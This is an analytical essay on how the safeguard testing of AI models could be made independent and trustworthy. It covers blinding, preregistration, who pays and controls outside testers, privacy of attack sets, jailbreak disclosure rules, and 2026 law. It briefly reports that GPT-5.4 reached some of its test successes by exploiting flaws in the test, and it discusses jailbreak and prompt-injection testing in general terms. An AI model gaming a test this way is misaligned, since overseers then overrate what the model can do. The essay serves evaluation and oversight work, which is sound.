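Removing a model's name doesn't disguise its style, so a blinded scorer may still recognize it. Clinical researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking assessors to guess which treatment each participant received. *Telehealth in Informal Caregivers of Stroke Survivors* describes a trial in which LeLaurin and colleagues did this. The guesses tended to match the true treatment, possibly because participants had accidentally revealed something about it.

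AI testers could run the same check. Human judges would say which of two models wrote each of 200 answers, half from each. If they were only guessing, they would get between 43% and 57% right about 95% of the time. Higher accuracy would suggest that the masking had failed. The judges should guess before they score the answers, or they might attribute the harmful ones to the older model.

If the masking fails, another model could rewrite all the answers in a neutral style, but the rewriting might also remove or add harmful details. Masking is also less effective when the judge is a model, because it may score familiar phrasing more favorably even without identifying the source. A judge unrelated to either model protects better against that bias. Masking is unnecessary when a program can check whether an attack worked.

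### Plans written after the results

A developer could run the whole test, see that the new model does well, and only then file the plan. The registration would be worthless even though its time stamp was real. Even honest researchers rarely start with no idea of the result. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* acknowledges that its plan came after two earlier studies had shown the pattern it was testing. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) registered a separate plan for each model, but used what was learned from earlier models to set the pass marks for later ones. *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (2026) discloses that its time stamps came from the researchers' own computers, so outsiders can't confirm the dates.

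*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template that asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts and which models they tried. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on whether an initial number pulls a model's later estimates towards it. Depending on the version, the effect was strongly positive, absent or strongly negative. A researcher who had tried even a few dozen versions before registering one would have a good idea of its result.

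Disclosure depends on the developer's honesty, so held-out scenarios are a better safeguard. A developer can still run pilots on scenarios of its own, but it can't learn the result of a test whose contents it doesn't have. Carro and colleagues also suggest letting outside reviewers require small changes to the plan, which would force a developer that had already run the test to run it again.

### Two months between models

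Carro and colleagues concede that their protocol is poorly suited to very short timelines. Anthropic published browser results for Opus 4.8 in May and for Opus 5 in July, which leaves little time to write, review and register a new plan for each model.

Developers can usually reuse a pre-registration plan. Anthropic used 129 browser environments in both May and July, so a plan filed in May could have covered the July test with few changes. Registration would take the least work for routine tests with settled methods, though Carro and colleagues think it is of little use there. Those methods are also less settled than they look, since an update to one of Anthropic's coding tests lowered the score of an unchanged Opus 4.8.

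A standing plan could also set a rule for choosing which older model to compare with, before anyone knows which model that will be. If Anthropic had committed to using its most robust existing model, the same measured rates would have given a different main browser result for Opus 5 with thinking: an attack success rate four times that of Sonnet 5, instead of an 88% reduction from Opus 4.8.

Many major medical journals made advance registration a condition of publishing a trial. But a developer publishes its own system card, so no editor can reject an unregistered result.

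## Does an outside tester remove the conflict of interest?

An outside tester may still have reasons to please the developer, because the developer often picks and pays the tester and can decide what the tester may see and publish. But an outside tester could hold the developer to a registered plan, write attacks the developer has never seen and score the results without knowing which model produced them.

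### Five kinds of outsider

Anthropic hired a firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack Claude Code's auto mode. In such arrangements, a contract settles the scope of the test and who may publish the results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers and testers usually negotiate these contracts case by case and keep them confidential. Some developers don't name the tester.

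METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, works without payment from developers. Donations provide most of its funding, and it refuses those from employees of leading AI companies. But it needs developers' permission to test unreleased models, and they let it use their models extensively for free.

Government institutes such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute are publicly funded, but a developer can usually refuse them early access. The developer may also shape the test. For example, the UK institute tried its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 on malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* describes an agreement under which developers could have the company test their models and then choose whether the US institute saw the results.

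In a bug bounty, a developer pays people who find successful attacks. Researchers can also work uninvited, as Johann Rehberger did in his attack on auto mode, but they can test only what the public can use.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who sees the raw data | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired firm | Developer | Developer | Both, by contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract, often the developer |
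| Unpaid evaluator with access | Both must agree | Donors, while the developer gives free use | Evaluator, within the access it gets | Evaluator sees what the developer shares | Varies, but the developer can usually withhold confidential details |
| Government institute | Government, if the developer agrees | Taxpayers | Mostly the institute | Institute sees what the developer shares | Institute, within its agreement |
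| Bug bounty | Developer | Developer, for successes | Developer | Developer sees every submission | Developer, through a nondisclosure agreement |
| Uninvited researcher | Nobody | Researcher or employer | Researcher | Researcher sees only their own tests | Researcher |

A developer that controls which results are published can bias the reported failure rate even if every tester is honest. Suppose it hires three equally good teams to test its new model, and their measured attack success rates vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest of the three will average about 7.5%. If the old model's rate was 20% and the developer publishes only the lowest new result, it will report a reduction of about 63% on average instead of 50%.

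Access to the raw data can change a result even more. OpenAI describes a METR test that estimated how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured in human working time. The first estimate was about 13 hours. People then reviewed the model's work, which a tester given only the scores could not have done, and found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the test. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

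### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best causal evidence that auditors' incentives matter comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by a firm they hire and pay. The rules barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to decertify auditors who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the audits were unreliable.

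Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. By random assignment, 233 plants came under the new system and 240 stayed under the old one. The new system changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
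2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was less than a proper audit would usually cost.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

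Under the old system, auditors reported that about 85% of readings met the legal limit, but about 56% of the colleges' readings did. The new system closed 81% of that gap. The problem had been worst for some air pollutants. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but 59% did.

Average reported pollution was 0.10 standard deviations higher under the new system. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the difference didn't arise just because better auditors had joined the new system.

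Actual emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the most from an accurate report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations.

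Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much the source of payment mattered on its own. They doubt that some of the changes would work alone. For example, if a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep shopping for lenient ones. The fee for accuracy probably had a separate effect, because reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when it began. But the fee began at the same time for every plant in the new system, so something else could have caused the increase.

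### What would carry over to AI?

The repeat visits would be the easiest part to copy. A second team could attack a random fifth of the scenarios in a developer's test, using the same version of the model. If the first team reports no successes in 300 scenarios and the second succeeds in 12 of the 60 it tries, attackers as good as the second team could probably succeed in about 20% of all 300.

Linking pay to agreement between the teams would be riskier. Unlike a pollution reading, an attack success rate has no single correct value because it depends on the attacker's skill, so the first team might be honest but less inventive. A bonus for agreement could also discourage testers from trying unusual attacks.

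Random assignment requires enough testers who can do the same work. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Brundage and colleagues describe only a small number of specialised private evaluators for leading AI models, often with different areas of expertise. Random assignment would sometimes choose an evaluator without the right expertise, such as a biology specialist to test a web browser.

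Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund, similar to Gujarat's central pool, to which the leading AI companies would contribute. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, start the fund. Pooling the money would stop any one company from directly rewarding a lenient tester. However, unlike the plants in Gujarat, which had no say in who audited them, the companies could jointly favour testers who caused little trouble if they also controlled the fund.

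Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and business customers. Insurers are a promising choice because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The paper doesn't recommend a particular funding model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

The size of the effect in Gujarat is a poor guide to its size in AI testing. Some auditors there charged so little that they probably hadn't taken all the readings they reported, and nobody has shown anything comparable among AI testers. Gujarat's regulator also punished bad results, while an accurate report of an AI model's failures might bring no penalty, though the developer would still have reasons to fix what the tester found.

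### Terms for an independent test

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out the most detailed proposal for AI. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the company they audit, and their pay would not depend on the result. They would choose their own methods and measures. If a company refused access without a good reason, they would count the refusal against it. The proposal also calls for public registers of conflicts of interest and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain business from the proposal.

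One proposed rule would keep an auditor from relying too heavily on a single client by limiting that client's share of the auditor's yearly fees. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15%. An auditor that earns equal fees from each client would need at least ten clients to meet the first limit and seven to meet the second. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that these limits may be unrealistic when so few companies build leading models, and suggest that AI may need a higher one.

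They also want auditors to keep testing separate from consulting. Their example is the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. The AI equivalent would be a security company that helps build a model's defences and then certifies them. But a strict separation could rule out useful work like Apollo's on auto mode, where Anthropic used some of Apollo's attacks to strengthen the classifier that Apollo then re-tested.

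METR, Transluce, RAND and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and it has published a shorter standard called AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard bars payment that depends on results and requires testers to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Reports should also identify the tester and state the scope, the limits on access and any restrictions on publication. A reader could use that information to fill in most of the table of arrangements for any particular test.

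In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI asks outside testers to state what claim they tested, which model and safeguards they used, how much effort they allowed and how they checked that the result was valid. Those details would prevent many of the faulty comparisons between attack success rates. But the guidance doesn't cover who should choose or pay the tester, or whether the developer may block publication. A developer could commission three reports and publish only the most favourable one, and that report could still follow all of the guidance.

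OpenAI also asks outsiders who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its own coding assistant. This gives OpenAI some influence over the method, but the request is sensible because a poor set-up can make a model look less capable than it is.

### Access in exchange for goodwill

Outsiders need a developer's permission to test a model before release or without its safeguards, and the developer can refuse it the next time. Brundage and colleagues warn that this puts implicit pressure on testers to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even when the developer doesn't pay them.

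METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually candid about this pressure. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning so it could assess the risk that AI agents would operate inside the companies without permission. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements. They could still remove their own confidential information, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also withdraw without the public knowing until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

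METR says its need for good working relationships affected its judgement calls. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and these choices are reasonable for a report about a shared risk. But a comparison of attack success rates would be of little use if the tester avoided making any company look worse than its rivals.

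The arrangement is still much better than what came before. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit, because it consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations under nondisclosure agreements.

Special access can also make a test less realistic. If a developer knows which account belongs to the tester, it can exempt that account from the monitoring that would block an ordinary attacker, or watch it more closely than it would watch others. A test of the whole product is therefore more convincing if the developer doesn't know it is happening.

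### Keeping the attacks from the developer

An outsider who attacks a model over the internet normally sends every attack to the developer's computers. The developer could store the attacks and train its next model on them, so they would no longer be held out from the training data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that testers therefore need privacy from developers as much as developers need it from testers.

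The simplest protection is for developers to agree not to view, keep or train on test material without the tester's consent. Brundage and colleagues want developers to do this, but report that companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on the material. Testers can also plant distinctive strings of text in it. If a later model can reproduce one, the test was probably in its training data.

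A technical solution is to run the test in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer loads the encrypted model, the tester loads the encrypted attacks, and only the results they have agreed to share come out. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

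If a tester keeps its attacks secret, the developer can't fix the weaknesses behind them. The tester could release some attacks and hold back the rest, but it would eventually run out of secret ones. A tester that started with 300 scenarios and released 100 after each new model would have none left after three models. That would take about six months if models came out every two months, the interval between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

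Governments already use some private test material. The US standards agency NIST has started a programme of independent evaluations on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary of that advice, they should still withhold sensitive material, such as details of jailbreaks, to prevent misuse and keep it out of training data.

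### Who may publish a successful attack?

Developers often require people who test their models for jailbreaks to keep the results confidential. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object to the terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and similar weapons. Participants must sign nondisclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement bars them from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed them. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

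The developers also grade how serious each submission is, often by rules they don't publish. That gives them discretion over a result that could embarrass them. If a developer reports no serious jailbreaks from a bounty, it may be that nobody found one, or that the developer graded the findings as minor.

Researchers outside the bounties have fewer options. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong remedy for jailbreaks, which take long-term work across several disciplines to fix. Researchers may also worry about losing their accounts or facing legal action, since searching for harmful answers can violate a developer's terms of use.

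A temporary ban on publication is easy to justify, because a working jailbreak could help a criminal before the developer has fixed it. But a permanent ban also hides how often developers' safeguards fail. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers should be free to describe their findings in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed, and to warn governments and other affected developers immediately. They also want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports and publish how often jailbreaks occur and how long fixes take. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he knows these problems firsthand but also has a stake in how developers treat testers.

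Anthropic has shown that less restrictive terms are possible. Its separate programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is unpaid but requires no nondisclosure agreement. Researchers can publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other developers.

### What the law requires in December 2026

A law can require a developer to test its model, or to disclose any testing by outsiders, without requiring that outsiders test it.

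The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, but lets them run the evaluations themselves. Developers can also sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives them a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks.

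The code exempts a signatory from using outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and couldn't appoint any. Brundage and colleagues note that the shortage of testers could limit how much outside evaluation the code produces. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

After release, signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access for research on systemic risks. This access must include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' material without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. These terms address several of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaints. But the evaluators' reports go to the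 EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to disclose their use of outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which has to describe their approach to using third parties. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

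New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, and it too requires transparency rather than outside tests.

These laws would do little to verify Anthropic's reported 88% reduction in successful browser attacks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Leaking one customer's email falls far short of that. The laws are much more likely to cover jailbreak tests for biological weapons or major cyberattacks.

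In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would place evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators who worked there every day could learn the systems well and see evidence that system cards leave out. They could also become too close to the people they were checking, so it would matter who appointed and paid them.

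The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is weaker. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google, Meta or the US and Chinese governments. According to The Next Web, it promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines. If developers decide when testing is appropriate, they have much the same discretion as before.

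### The case against compulsory outside tests

The shortage of testers is the most serious practical objection. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of leading models. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes METR as saying that it and other independent organisations feel "woefully under-resourced". A law that suddenly required a test of every new model would create far more work than these people could do well.

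Gujarat made pollution audits compulsory, and plants bought them for less than it cost to measure the pollution. A similar market for AI audits could produce reports that meet the legal requirement without identifying any problems. Readers might then trust an attack success rate more because an outsider measured it, even though the outsider used weaker attacks than the developer's own staff.

Outsiders also know less about the system. They often have only days or weeks, and far less computing power, to test a model that the developer has studied for months. Brundage and colleagues describe software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and developers who change a model during a test without telling the tester. These problems could make attacks fail for reasons unrelated to the model's resistance. Outside tests should therefore add to a developer's own tests, not replace them.

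Working with outsiders also takes developers' time. A participant in the online discussion *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* recalled how hard it was to keep a model running for METR while Anthropic rebuilt the systems around it. Large companies can spare this time more easily than small ones. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation for their own benefit.

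Every additional person with access to a model could leak information about it. Testers can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits information to a small group within METR. The risk also depends on the test. Someone testing for prompt injection only needs to send material to the model and see what it does, and doesn't need a copy of the model. Access to a version without safeguards against weapons research is much more dangerous, because a thief could use the tester's account to get help with a weapon.

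The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) concludes that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts". The forum represents the companies that would be affected if outside testing were mandatory, but testing selectively makes sense while testers are scarce. Testers could concentrate on the most dangerous capabilities and recheck a random sample of developers' other results. If developers didn't know in advance which results would be checked, even a small sample would give them a reason to be careful with every result.

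These objections carry little weight against requiring developers to disclose the terms of tests that already take place. A developer that cites an outside result could state who chose and paid the tester, who set the scope, who saw the raw data and who could block publication. It could also state how many other outside tests it had commissioned on the same model. These disclosures would take a few lines in a system card and require no additional testers.
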